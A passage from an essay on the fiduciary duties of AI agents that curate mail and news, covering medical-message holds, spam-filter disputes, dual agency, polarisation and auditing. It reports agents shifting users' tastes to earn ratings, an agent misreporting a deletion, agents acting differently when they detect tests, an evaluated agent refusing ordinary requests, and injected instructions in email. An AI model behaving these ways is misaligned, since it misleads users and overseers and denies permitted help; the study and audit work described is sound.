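A woman waiting for biopsy results tells her agent on Wednesday to hold any messages from the hospital until Sunday, because her daughter is getting married on Saturday. Under section 8.11 of the agency Restatement, an agent's duty to pass on information is subject to the principal's instructions, so she may ask for this. Medical ethics also recognises a right not to know. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine says doctors should generally respect a patient's wish not to receive information about their health.

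On Thursday the hospital writes that another test found a dangerous infection and that she must come in that day. Her instruction literally covers this message, but she evidently wanted to postpone bad news that could wait four days. A reasonable agent would therefore tell her that the hospital needs to speak to her urgently, without giving the result. A careful agent would have asked on Wednesday what to do about urgent messages.

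The case would be much harder if she had answered, "Hide those too." An adult with capacity may refuse treatment even at the risk of death, so it would be odd if she could not also refuse an email. But Warner's draft bill would require an agent to follow directions and also forbid it to cause its user reasonably foreseeable harm. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) suggests considering how severe, likely and sudden a harm is, and whether it would affect anyone else. An infection that she could pass to the wedding guests is a stronger reason to interrupt than a slow-growing tumour.

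An operator unwilling to hide urgent medical messages should tell her so when she asks, so that she can turn off notifications or give her sister the password instead. Accepting the instruction and secretly ignoring it would be the worst option, because she would plan her week believing the agent was following it. A request never to see hospital mail needs an end date, because circumstances will change and she would otherwise not see the consequences of her instruction.

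### An agent that makes its user easier to please

An agent can get better ratings by improving the briefing or by changing the reader. Suppose the teacher would now rate a good report on the council 7 out of 10 and a crime story 6, but after a month of crime stories would come to like them and rate each one 9. With one rating a month, a year of council reports would total 84 points. A year of crime stories would total 105, because the first would score 6 and the other eleven 9 each.

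The crime stories were worth only 72 points by the teacher's original tastes, but switching to them was an excellent idea by the new ones. Neither judgment is obviously right. An agent judged only by the new tastes could earn approval by changing what the teacher likes. But using only the old tastes would count against an agent that introduced the teacher to jazz, even if the teacher came to love it.

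*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Micah Carroll and colleagues, shows that training methods which treat preferences as fixed can reward a system for influencing them in ways that people may not want. The paper compares eight definitions of what a system should aim for when preferences can change, and finds that each either allows undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious. Limiting how far ahead a system optimises helps only partly, because a system can change someone's tastes without planning to.

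Fiduciary law can't settle which tastes are better, but it can regulate the operator's reasons and methods. An operator that trains its agent on a year of ratings should check whether the agent is getting better ratings by changing people's interests. It should also tell users about large changes in what they are shown. The teacher might read: "In March, a third of your briefing was local news. Now it is a tenth. Do you want to keep it that way?" If the operator earns more from crime stories, the shift toward them also raises a conflict of interest, even if the teacher now enjoys them.

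### Obedience or open paternalism?

If an agent does strictly what users ask, they can check whether it complied, and its operator has no licence to try to improve them. Most of the cases where strict obedience looks foolish involve an agent taking instructions too literally, and it can avoid this by interpreting them reasonably. People still disagree about whether an agent should follow a clear instruction from a user who understands it when the agent has good reason to expect a bad result.

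Lazar's modest, open paternalism would let the agent do a little more than obey. If the teacher has read eleven posts about the merger since ten o'clock, the agent could offer to save the rest for the morning. It could also add one article a day from outside the teacher's usual interests and label it as an addition. The teacher can decline the offer or turn off the extra article, so neither restricts what they can do. Quietly moving angry posts down the list is much harder to defend, even if it works, because the teacher can't object to something they don't know about.

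Erickson takes a similar view of chatbots. An agent with fiduciary duties would refuse to give advice on self-harm, but it would answer a question about vaping and add a warning, as a good adviser would. Few ordinary news articles are dangerous enough to justify more than a warning.

Openness doesn't remove every objection to paternalism. A friend who says "you should read something more cheerful" offers one opinion among many, but an operator giving the same advice to ten million people could change what a country talks about. The operator is also likely to see its own idea of a healthy news diet as common sense.

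The best compromise is to set each feature's default according to how much people disagree about it. Almost everyone would want the agent to interrupt them about a court date or a gas leak, so an operator could reasonably turn those alerts on for all users and let them opt out. But people disagree deeply about how much politics is good for them, so features that try to improve someone's news diet should start switched off, though the agent may mention them once. This approach follows users' requests more closely than Lazar's proposal does, but keeps most of that proposal's appeal.

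### Asking, recording and undoing

Nobody needs to decide which self is the real one if the agent can bring the disagreement to the user. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization*, want systems to distinguish what users have said from what software has inferred, and to let users correct both. They also suggest recording how long each preference should last. The teacher's profile might look like this after a few weeks:

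| Preference | Where it came from | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Less outrage | The teacher wrote it on 3 March | Until the teacher changes it |
| Leave out insults but keep news of disputes | The teacher's answer to a question on 12 March | Until the teacher changes it |
| More about the school merger | A guess based on 14 clicks | Two weeks, unless the teacher confirms it |
| No politics after nine in the evening | A block the teacher set on 20 March | Until the morning after the teacher cancels it |

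The agent can use clicks as a reason to ask the teacher a question, or to fill gaps where the teacher has said nothing, but not to overrule a written instruction. When the agent departs from the profile, it should say so beside the item: "This post is angry, but it has the new date of the vote." The teacher can accept the exception or tell the agent not to make it again. *PILOT* (2025), a study of tools for controlling Bluesky feeds, found that people's experiences depended on whether they could understand what the system had recorded and check its effects.

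This procedure requires extra effort from users, a problem that Lazar and colleagues admit has no easy solution. Eleven changes in ten days may be tolerable for one video app, but that rate would soon become a chore across two inboxes, several newspapers and three social networks. An agent should save its questions for conflicts that would noticeably change the briefing, and ask them together at a quiet time such as Sunday morning, when users are also less likely to answer impulsively than at midnight.

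The wording of a question can also determine the answer. Many people would say yes to both "Do you want to stay informed about the merger?" and "Do you want a break from the merger?" An operator that earns money from long sessions would be tempted to ask only the first. The agent should offer both options in the same question, and the operator should keep a copy of the wording in case someone challenges it.

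Changing a preference later doesn't undo the effects it has already had. The teacher can restore council news in May, but if the council voted in April, the teacher will have missed the chance to speak. The procedure is therefore safest for matters of taste, and the operator still needs safeguards against hiding deadlines and legal notices.

### What users may lose by delegating

Even an agent that followed every instruction perfectly could leave its user worse off, because people partly discover what they care about by choosing between things. A teacher who never sees an article on beekeeping, because nothing in their profile suggests it, may never find out that it interests them. Goodman quotes a warning by Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher that a shopping agent trained on past purchases could become "a machine for freezing the self". She points out that a consumer-protection law can't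 address the harm of handing over mental work.

Brown argues that recommendations can also have the opposite effect, prompting people to question who they are, much as a good friend's advice does, if they can see why something appeared. The teacher might learn something they hadn't noticed from the explanation "You saved three articles about allotments".

Some evidence suggests that noticing for oneself matters. Barua and colleagues cite research on people who track habits such as exercise or phone use. Keeping a record by hand tends to change behaviour, but the benefit disappears when software collects the same data automatically, even if it does so accurately. Similarly, a teacher who used to delete newsletters every morning may have had a better sense of how much rubbish they had subscribed to.

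A fiduciary doesn't normally have to teach clients its trade, as a solicitor doesn't have to train a house buyer in property law. But the teacher is supposed to supervise the agent through instructions, and someone who has forgotten what an unfiltered inbox looks like will give worse instructions and miss more mistakes. The agent could offer to leave one channel unsorted each Friday, then let the teacher compare their ten choices with the ten it would have made. The differences would give the agent better evidence of what the teacher wants than another month of clicks, and the teacher would get some practice at choosing.

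## What does the agent owe to senders, publishers and the public?

A curating agent works for one person, but its choices affect others. When the schoolteacher's agent archives a newsletter, misses a landlord's letter or cuts an article to two lines, the writer, who didn't choose the agent, may lose something.

Fiduciary law offers little to senders, publishers and the public, because the operator owes loyalty only to the teacher. Under section 7.02 of the Restatement of Agency, breaking a duty to the principal does not by itself make an agent liable to anyone else. An outsider has to show that the agent broke a duty it owed to them.

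Under Section 7.01, however, agents are liable for their own torts even when they were following the principal's instructions, and Riedl and Desai note that a principal's authority "never supersedes the law". An operator whose agent invented a bribery allegation against a local councillor could face a defamation claim even if the teacher was the only person who read the allegation.

### The right to refuse mail

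Under a 1967 federal law, anyone who received an advertisement they considered sexually provocative could have the Post Office order the sender to stop mailing them. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Rowan v. Post Office* (1970) after mail-order businesses challenged it. According to the summary on Justia, a sender's right to communicate ends at the mailbox of someone who doesn't want the mail, and nobody can review the householder's decision. The householder alone decided what counted as provocative, so the Court accepted that someone could use the law to stop a dry goods catalogue.

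Five years earlier, in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court had protected people who wanted their mail. The First Amendment Encyclopedia explains that the law in that case made the Post Office hold back foreign "communist political propaganda" and send the addressee a postcard about it. The Court struck the law down, recognising a right to receive information for the first time. Together, the two cases let recipients decide which mail they receive.

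*Rowan* applies well to a curating agent when the user has given an instruction. If the teacher tells the agent to hide everything from a political party, the party has no more reason to complain than the mail-order firms had. But Chief Justice Burger said that only an affirmative act by the addressee limits the mailer's right (quoted in EBSCO's *Rowan v. U.S. Post Office Department*, 2023). The teacher has taken no such act when the agent merely guesses that she would not want the party's emails.

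Because of that gap, an operator that hides mail for its own reasons can't defend itself by citing the recipient's right to refuse mail. The party still has no constitutional claim, because the First Amendment restrains the government and not a private operator.

### The dispute over Gmail's spam filter

American Republicans have argued for four years that Gmail's spam filter treated them unfairly. In a 2022 study from North Carolina State University, Gmail marked about 68% of Republican campaign emails as spam and 8% of Democratic ones, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive RNC Suit Against Google Over Spam Filters*. Axios' *Gmail filters more likely to weed out GOP emails* (2022) reported that Outlook and Yahoo marked a larger share of Democratic emails as spam, though the gap was smaller. The pattern largely held when the researchers compared emails of similar length, readability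 and format.

The Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google that October, claiming that Gmail had diverted its emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September, coinciding with its fundraising drives. Goldman (2026) recounts in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter* that the study was central to the case, although its authors criticised the RNC's reading of it. Reid objected in *The Conservative Bias Panic Comes for Gmail's Spam Detection* that the suit treated email providers as agents of senders rather than of inbox users.

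The courts sided with Google. In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit's *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026) described filtering as a service that Google provides to its users, and the RNC had said it was not a user. The court accepted that harm to the RNC was arguably foreseeable, but held that a duty of care towards senders would risk deterring useful spam filtering. Although the decision is not binding precedent, its reasoning suits curating agents, because an operator that owed a duty of care to all 400 of the morning's senders could hardly leave anything out.

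By then the chair of the Federal Trade Commission had tried a different argument. In *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail*, a letter to Google's parent company, Ferguson (2025) warned that partisan filtering might be unfair or deceptive to recipients, who expect to hear from their chosen candidates. This is a much better legal theory, because an operator that hid one party's emails to suit its own politics would be disloyal to any user who wanted them.

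Ferguson relied on press reports that Gmail had flagged links to WinRed, a Republican fundraising platform, as suspicious. But the experts that the security journalist Krebs (2025) consulted said WinRed's sending practices looked more like spam than those of ActBlue, its Democratic equivalent. According to TechRadar's *The FTC thinks Gmail is discriminating with “partisan” spam filters*, Google said its filters "apply equally" whatever the sender's ideology. No enforcement case appears to have followed.

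The pressure seems to have worked anyway. On 15 September 2025 Google announced that Gmail had stopped using data from SURBL, a Dutch blocklist service. emailexpert's *The Reputation Service That Got Caught in Political Crossfire* portrays SURBL as having been sacrificed for political reasons. In August 2026 Google announced a scheme for political senders. *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that campaigns must register with an election authority, pass identity checks and keep the share of their emails that users mark as spam below 0.3% over 14 days. A campaign that emailed a million people once could therefore have nearly 3,000 of them mark the email as spam and still comply.

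A Democratic fundraiser said that Google had created a "VIP lane" for campaigns, according to *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026), a New York Times report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Google said the program keeps users in control of their inboxes. Cocito (2026), in *Gmail Verified Sender Program*, advises campaigns that the program neither bypasses the filters nor guarantees a place in the inbox.

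For an operator with a duty of loyalty, the reason for such a scheme would matter as much as its effect. Checking that a campaign is who it claims to be helps users because it exposes fraud. Letting through unwanted appeals to placate a regulator or a political party puts the operator's interests ahead of users' interests, even if no money changes hands. A fair process for senders to report mistakes is easier to defend, because users also lose when the agent hides messages they would have wanted.

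### Friends who never agreed to the agent

A friend emails the teacher about her divorce. The teacher's agent summarises the message and perhaps notes in its memory that the friend is moving house. The friend chose to tell the teacher, and people have long let secretaries open their post. But the agent may keep a copy for a company that also sells advertising, which a secretary doesn't normally do.

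US federal wiretap law generally requires consent from only one party to a conversation, while California requires everyone's consent for confidential communications. *In re Google Inc. Gmail Litigation* (2013) concerned Google's scanning of emails to target advertisements and build profiles. Google argued that people who wrote to Gmail users had implicitly agreed to the scanning. A federal judge in California rejected the argument at an early stage and let most of the case continue.

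What an operator may do with the friend's message should depend on the purpose. It may use the message to do the job the teacher asked for, such as sorting it or drafting a reply. It should not build a profile of the friend or train a model on her words on the teacher's consent alone, because the teacher can't waive the friend's interests. The data rule that Genasci Smith and colleagues propose requires only the user's consent, so it doesn't protect the friend from these uses. European data protection law protects her better. Its exemption for purely personal activities may exempt the teacher, but not a company that supplies the means of processing.

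A teacher can't always decide alone whether to share a message with an agent. When a parent emails a teacher about a pupil's epilepsy, the parent is writing to the school, which may forbid staff to run such emails through outside software. A careful operator would let users exclude whole accounts or senders before the agent opens anything.

If the agent answers mail, the parent also has an interest in knowing who is replying. Riedl and Desai point out that it matters in agency law whether third parties know whom they are dealing with, and that computer scientists have largely ignored the question. A parent might write more cautiously, or phone instead, if they knew that no teacher would see the letter.

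### Legal notices that nobody read

On 1 May the teacher's landlord emails to say that the rent will rise unless the teacher objects within 30 days. The agent mistakes the message for marketing and archives it.

The landlord has probably lost nothing. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, an email is received once it enters a system that the recipient uses for messages of that kind and can retrieve it from, in a form the system can process. The version published by the Massachusetts Legislature adds that this applies "even if no individual is aware of its receipt". *The Spam Filter Ate My E-Mail* (Bindman, 2013) explains that if receipt depended on reading, people could avoid unwelcome notices by not opening them, and senders could rarely prove that anyone had read them.

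The Act covers only people who have agreed to deal with each other electronically, though a court can infer that agreement from the circumstances. It also leaves other law to determine the effect of a notice, so a lease's requirement of notice by post still applies.

Bindman found that the drafters had not considered spam filters, which has led to arguments about messages blocked before they reach the recipient's system. If someone offers to sell fifty sofas and an outside filter deletes the buyer's acceptance on its way in, it is unclear whether the acceptance counts as having arrived. There is usually less doubt with a curating agent, because it works on messages already in the inbox. If the operator counts as a legal agent, the teacher's position may be even worse, because Section 5.03 of the Restatement generally treats a principal as knowing what the agent knows, if it matters to the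 agent's work.

Courts have little patience with technical excuses. In *Fox v. American Airlines* (2004), lawyers blamed a computer problem for failing to act on a notice the court had emailed. The appeals court called this an updated version of "my dog ate my homework".

Bindman would make senders responsible for the address and format of a message and recipients responsible for their filters, because those are what each side controls. In one example, a television manufacturer has to tell customers about a recall but wants few of them to respond, so it fills the email with large fonts and coloured text that spam filters tend to catch. Landlords and lenders could do the same to curating agents by making an important notice read like a newsletter. A sender who does this should not be able to rely on the notice.

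In an honest case, the loss falls on the user, so protection must come mainly from the operator's duty of care to the user. Senders might like an automatic reply such as "the recipient's agent did not show this message", and it could be valuable if the message were about a gas leak at the school. But such replies would also reveal to every marketer and debt collector what the teacher reads, which the duty of confidentiality forbids unless the teacher has agreed. The teacher could allow them only for the school and the doctor's surgery, and other people with urgent news can telephone.

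### Publishers who lose readers

In March 2025, the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of Google searches that produced an AI summary, compared with 15% of searches that didn't. The two kinds of search may differ in other ways, so the summaries might not explain the whole gap. A morning briefing could reduce a newspaper's traffic more than a search summary does, because the teacher would otherwise have opened the paper's front page and perhaps read several stories.

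Publishers have limited legal protection against agents' summaries of their articles. Copyright covers how a journalist words an article but not the facts in it, so a newspaper will usually struggle to challenge a two-line summary in different words. An operator would be in a much weaker legal position if its agent reproduced most of an article or got around a paywall for someone who had not subscribed.

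Loyalty does not require an operator to send readers to a website they don't want to visit. Some features help both publishers and readers, such as a prominent link that lets the teacher check the summary. But the teacher also has a long-term interest in the local paper's survival, which individual clicks don't reflect. The paper might close if all its readers stopped visiting, even though losing one reader's visits won't close it.

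Paying publishers would address this more directly than sending them traffic. Individual licensing deals give an operator a reason to favour its partners, as the section on operators' profits explained. Radio stations avoid a similar problem with music by buying blanket licences, under which playing one more song usually costs nothing extra. If every operator paid into a common fund by a fixed formula, none would save or earn money by choosing one newspaper's report over another's. The formula would still need to reward reporting that people value, and publishers would fight over it.

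### When one company works for both sides

Google offers tools that write emails and tools that sort them, so its model may both write a bookshop's sales email and determine whether the teacher sees it.

An operator has a conflict when it uses discretion for both sides in the same exchange, which agency law calls dual agency. Supplying a model to both sides doesn't automatically create that conflict, just as one firm can print stationery for both sides of a lawsuit. In a dual agency, the consent rules in section 8.06 apply to both principals, so the operator must tell each of them about the double role and anything else that would affect their judgement.

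Full disclosure is hard when one side's secrets are valuable to the other. Suppose the shop has told its writing tool that anyone who ignores Monday's offer will get a bigger discount on Friday. The operator must either betray the shop by using this in the teacher's briefing or withhold something useful that the teacher would want to know.

*Kelly v Cooper* (1993), an appeal from Bermuda to the Privy Council in London, suggests one solution. An estate agent was selling two neighbouring houses for different owners. Ross Perot, the American businessman, agreed to buy one and then made an offer for the other, whose owner accepted without knowing about the first deal. The owner argued that he could have asked for more if he had known. The court found no breach, because anyone who hires an estate agent knows that the agent works for competing sellers and must keep each one's secrets.

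The teacher's situation differs from that of the two homeowners in Bermuda, although an operator could likewise say that everyone knows Google serves both shops and shoppers. The homeowners were not on opposite sides of the same deal, and the teacher has trusted the operator to judge a message that the operator helped write.

The operator should at least keep the two systems apart, so that the sorting agent knows nothing about the bookshop's email beyond its contents. That may not remove all favouritism. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that language models tended to score their own summaries above others that human judges considered equally good. The operator could test for this by having another company's model rewrite a sample of emails and checking whether the agent ranks them differently.

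For sales emails, separation and a clear notice to both sides are probably enough for valid consent. The notice might read, "We also write emails for some businesses that contact you, and we give them no priority." If the teacher and the landlord are negotiating the rent, each wants the other to give way and consent offers much less protection, so they should use agents from different operators.

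### When everyone's agent makes the same mistake

Suppose 1,000 parents use curating agents, and each agent has a one-in-ten chance of missing the council's notice about the school merger. If the agents make mistakes independently, about 100 parents miss the notice and the rest can tell them. If the agents all use the same model and judge the notice the same way, there is a one-in-ten chance that all 1,000 parents miss it.

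Each parent faces the same risk in both cases, so the operator might satisfy its duty of care to each of them. But only the shared model makes it at all likely that no parents will attend the council's meeting. A duty owed to each user separately can't easily account for that difference.

The WinRed dispute suggests how much senders might lose when several email providers' filters fail at once. *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026) describes a study in which two economists found that first-time donations through WinRed fell 75% below normal across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo in the summer of 2025, a drop they attributed to spam filtering. Including an earlier problem at Outlook, they estimated the loss at 142,126 donations worth $117 million. That is more than $800 per donation, which seems high for first-time online gifts, so the number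 of missing donations may be more informative than the dollar figure.

### Reranking a feed to reduce hostility

Agents that act alike can also change how people feel about each other. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested this in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (*Science*, 2025). For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 X users browsed with an extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. The extension showed some participants fewer of these posts and others more, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

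Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Seeing fewer hostile posts made those feelings about two points warmer, and seeing more made them about two points colder. The effect did not detectably differ between Democrats and Republicans. The researchers compared the size of the change to roughly three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation.

A two-point change is small for any one person, and ten days is too short to tell whether it would last or grow. The method matters more for curating agents. The extension worked without X's cooperation, so an operator with ten million users could use the same method to shift people in either direction.

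### Communicative justice

Lazar (2024), in *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, asks what companies with this power should aim for. Lazar argues that theories of free expression offer too little guidance, because they assume that healthy public debate will emerge if the limits on speech are right. When almost anyone can publish, attention becomes the scarce resource, and someone has to decide where it goes.

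Lazar describes amplification on a scale from zero to one. A post scores zero if no recommender shortlists it for anyone, and one if it tops everybody's list. A local reporter whose story about the merger scores zero is free to publish it but has no audience. Lazar and colleagues later defined communicative justice as equitably satisfying people's interests in sharing, receiving and deliberating about information, so the reporter has a claim as well as the reader.

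It doesn't follow that the teacher's own agent should set aside a place for the reporter. No single reader decides how a town distributes its attention, though an operator with a million users largely might. Lazar also argues that good results aren't enough to justify power over communication, which must be used in the right way by someone with proper authority. An operator that quietly calmed the political feelings of ten million people might mean well, but nobody would have authorised it to do so and its users could not object.

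Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025) that an AI assistant is misaligned if it unduly favours one of four parties (the AI system itself, its user, its developer or society) at another's expense. It may favour the developer over the user, the problem that the duty of loyalty addresses. It may also favour the user over society, for example by flooding a council with fake objections to the merger on the teacher's behalf.

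Gabriel and Keeling think AI systems should be aligned with principles that come out of a fair process. They don't think it is enough for a system to follow the user's intentions. They also don't think it is enough for developers to make systems helpful, honest and harmless, because someone still has to justify the resulting behaviour to people who disagree about values. Their view explains why third parties matter, but it leaves open who should apply the principles when an agent chooses ten items for one teacher to read at breakfast.

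### Do civic aims belong inside loyalty?

The agent could treat civic aims as part of the user's own interests, since the user has to live in the society they affect. Lazar and colleagues want recommenders to represent societal values alongside personal preferences. They argue that people may want a public sphere that supports democracy but never face a single choice that expresses this. Serving each person's short-term interests could then produce a result that most of them would have rejected in advance.

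Courts have resisted similar arguments in trust law. In *Cowan v Scargill*, an English case reported in 1985, trustees appointed by the miners' union refused to approve a pension fund's investments abroad or in industries that competed with coal, because they believed a strong coal industry would help miners. The judge held that trustees must set aside their own political views and act in the beneficiaries' interests, which for a pension fund are usually financial. But he accepted that avoiding breweries, for example, might benefit them if they were all adults who strongly disapproved of alcohol.

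Curation should follow both parts of that ruling. If loyalty included an operator's view of what democracy needs, the operator could defend almost any ranking as good for the teacher in the long run. But some users share those aims, so an operator could offer Piccardi and colleagues' reranking as a setting, explain what it moves and let people switch it on. If the teacher switches it on, the agent is following the teacher's instruction when it reduces hostility.

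The law should limit how an agent can treat other people, even when the user consents to wronging them. The rules on defamation, wiretapping and fraud already work this way, and so should rules that protect a user's friends from being profiled. Legislatures could go a little further without choosing anyone's news. American phones, for example, receive national emergency alerts that their owners cannot turn off, and lawmakers could require agents to pass on a similarly short list of warnings. They could also require the largest operators to let independent researchers test whether millions of agents are missing the same public notices. A law requiring a balanced political feed would be a bad idea, and *Moody v. NetChoice* also makes it likely to fail in court.

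Relying on consent will lose some public benefit, because the people most hostile to their opponents are probably the least likely to switch on a setting that calms them. Governments, campaigners and newspapers can still try to persuade those people openly, without using the software that reads their mail.

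## How could a breach be detected, proved and remedied?

A user who agrees to a setting or a sponsored reading list can't easily check that the operator is doing what it described. A partner's article looks the same whether the agent chose it for its quality or for the partner's money, and the user has no second briefing to compare with the first.

### A bias of less than one story a day

The head teacher's agent shows 40 items a day. Suppose an honest ranking would take 10% of them from a newspaper group that pays the operator, and the payment raises that share to 12%. The difference is less than one extra story a day, which nobody would notice.

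Even if the head teacher had an honest feed for comparison, it would take months to be reasonably sure of the bias. The number of items needed from each feed is roughly:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the partner's shares of the two feeds. The 7.85 comes from choosing a test that raises a false alarm only 5% of the time when the feeds are alike and detects a real difference of this size 80% of the time.

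| Partner's share (honest share is 10%) | Items needed from each feed | Days at 40 items a day |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 14,700 | 369 |
| 12% | 3,800 | 96 |
| 15% | 680 | 17 |
| 20% | 200 | 5 |

The schoolteacher, who sees ten items a day, would need more than a year to detect a share of 12%. An auditor with 100 pairs of accounts could collect enough items in a day, but spreading the test over several weeks and varying the accounts' interests would be wiser, because one big story can reach every account on the same morning.

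A positive result would be a good reason to look at the operator's records, but it would not prove a breach. An auditor who tests 20 innocent publishers at the 5% level should expect one false alarm, and a real difference might only mean that the group published more about schools that month.

### What the operator's records could show

An action log lists what the agent did, such as archiving the landlord's email about the rent. Without one, the teacher may struggle to prove that the agent archived it. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that an agent currently uses its user's credentials, so the email provider's records would show that the teacher archived the message. They want agents to carry credentials that identify the user, the company in control and the limits of the agent's authority.

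Ordinary software should write the log, because a model's account of its own actions is unreliable. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) describes an agent that told a researcher it had deleted certain names from its memory. It had removed them from a file, but they remained in the text of the session, which the model could still read. Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI, 2026) also found mismatches between agents' claims and their actions in joint tests with its South Korean counterpart.

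For curation, a record of rejected items matters more than a log of actions. The June draft of the AI AGENT Act, from Senator Mark Warner's office, requires records of "actions taken on the user's behalf", but leaving out an article may not count as an action. A better record would list every item the agent considered, with its score, any payment connected with it and the model version. The teacher's agent rejects about 142,000 items a year. At a kilobyte each, recording them would take about 140 megabytes, so storage costs are not a good reason to omit them.

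The operator's hidden instructions to the model are often the best evidence of intent. Cheong and colleagues argue that without these instructions and the internal logs, outsiders can't tell whether a harmful result came from carelessness, recklessness or a deliberate trade-off. An operator could rewrite its instructions after a complaint, but this would be harder if it had to publish a digital fingerprint of each version, a short code computed from the text that changes with any edit. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal the instructions, but a court could later use it to check that the operator had handed over the real ones.

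### Paired accounts

Reading an agent's instructions won't reveal a bias that the model acquired in training, so auditors also need to test how the agent behaves. Investigators of housing discrimination have long sent out pairs of testers who differ in one respect. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), a firm told a Black tester that it had no flats available and told a white tester that it did. The Supreme Court held that the Black tester could sue over the false information, although she had never intended to rent.

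An auditor could test whether an agent favours its operator's advertisers by setting up two accounts with the same preferences and the same mail, except that a bookshop's offer comes from an advertiser in one and from a shop that doesn't advertise with the operator in the other. The auditor would have to repeat this many times, because a language model can give different results for the same input. For the newspaper group's payments, the cleanest test is to rerun the same morning's items without the payment. Outsiders can't switch the payment off, so they would need the operator's cooperation or a court order.

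*SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) uses a similar method in simulations. It tests 17 open-weight models as personal agents dealing with platforms that have their own interests, changing one pressure at a time. The platforms' data requests and the users' consent rules mattered more than the ranking of options. An auditor who checked only rankings could therefore miss an agent that discloses too much about its user.

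### Scripted tests and Loyal Agent Evals

Scripted scenarios take less work than paired accounts, because a tester writes the request and the expected response in advance and can reuse them on any agent. Daniel Greenwood built a set for Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative in *Loyal Agent Evals* (2026). Greenwood proposes that operators promise specific behaviour by contract, such as disclosing any commission that influences a recommendation, so that users could sue over a broken promise without first proving that the operator was a fiduciary. In April 2026, Greenwood found no such promises in the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok.

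The test has 40 consumer scenarios and 7 business ones. Greenwood ran it on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, which he gave a list of duties and one user's limits, including a maximum of $200 per purchase. Seven automatic scorers check specific points, such as whether the agent asked for confirmation before buying. A larger model, GPT-4o, then judges whether the whole response matches the expected one.

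In the April 2026 run, the judge passed 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all 7 business ones. In all seven failures, the agent refused a request that Greenwood thought it should have accepted. For example, when a hungry user asked for a restaurant, it replied that it dealt only with approved vendors such as Apple and Amazon. A curating agent given a similar list of duties might refuse to summarise a hospital letter. But the expected answers are open to dispute. In one "failure", the agent refused to produce a credit report on a named man, and many people would consider that refusal sensible.

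The results provide very little evidence about conflicts of interest, because the scorer for conflicts applied to only three scenarios, all of which the agent passed. An earlier version of the scorer also passed scenarios that contained no conflict, which Greenwood corrected by marking them "not applicable". The scorer for confirming purchases still has a similar weakness. It passed all 47 scenarios, including the restaurant request, in which the agent had nothing to buy.

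In one scenario, the agent is told that it earns a 3% commission on certain televisions and is then asked to recommend a television. A single answer can show whether the agent disclosed the commission, but not whether the commission changed its choice. Finding that out would take repeated runs with and without the commission.

Greenwood acknowledges that the test doesn't cover manipulation by outsiders, long conversations, incentives from training or the combined effect of many agents on a market. Greenwood also didn't measure how much the judge's scores vary between runs. The scenarios mostly concern shopping and business rules, so an operator couldn't use a high score as evidence that its agent ranks news fairly.

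Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and the Singaporean and South Korean researchers saw signs of this. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to do something similar, cutting their emissions when the software detected an official test. An auditor should therefore compare the results of scripted tests with results from ordinary accounts that the operator doesn't know about.

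### Tracing a breach to a company

Cheong and colleagues doubt that the usual ways of enforcing agency law will work for AI agents. A human agent who cheats risks income, reputation and sometimes prison, but software faces none of these risks. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) similarly finds it unclear how anyone could apply fines or social sanctions to an AI agent.

They also argue that an AI agent's loyalty is divided from the start. The companies that train the model, host it and build the product all shape its behaviour, and a stranger can too, by hiding instructions in an email. They conclude that AI agents can't yet fulfil the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience.

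This supports the proposal by Genasci Smith and colleagues to put the duties on companies instead of software. Responsibility is still hard to divide when one company trains the model and another runs the agent. Cheong and colleagues propose recording who shaped the system at each stage, when a company's rules overrode the user's instructions, and where the company's incentives conflicted with the user's goals. A publisher's payments should be easy to trace because they appear in the operator's accounts, but a slight bias from training would be much harder to attribute.

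### Who has to prove what?

A claimant normally has to prove every part of a case. In fiduciary law, however, once the claimant shows that the fiduciary had a conflict of interest, the fiduciary must prove that the beneficiary gave informed consent or, where the law allows this defence, that the transaction was fair.

Under agency law, taking the secret payment is already a breach, so the head teacher would not need to prove that the partner's share rose from 10% to 12%. An auditor looking for paid placement should start with the operator's contracts and accounts. The statistics matter more under Warner's draft, because its rule on self-interest requires some detriment to the user.

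Courts also tend to resolve doubts against a trustee who fails to keep proper records. The court applied a similar idea in *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case of 1722. A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith didn't produce the stones in court, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality. If an operator destroyed its ranking records, a court could similarly presume that it showed every partner story in the feed because it was paid to.

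Cheong and colleagues want courts to shift the burden of proof when the defendant controls the evidence, and they cite the EU's revised Product Liability Directive as an example. The directive lets courts order a company to disclose evidence and presume that a product was defective if the company refuses. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Because it covers lost personal data, it could help someone whose agent destroyed family emails, but not someone whose briefing favoured one of the company's business partners.

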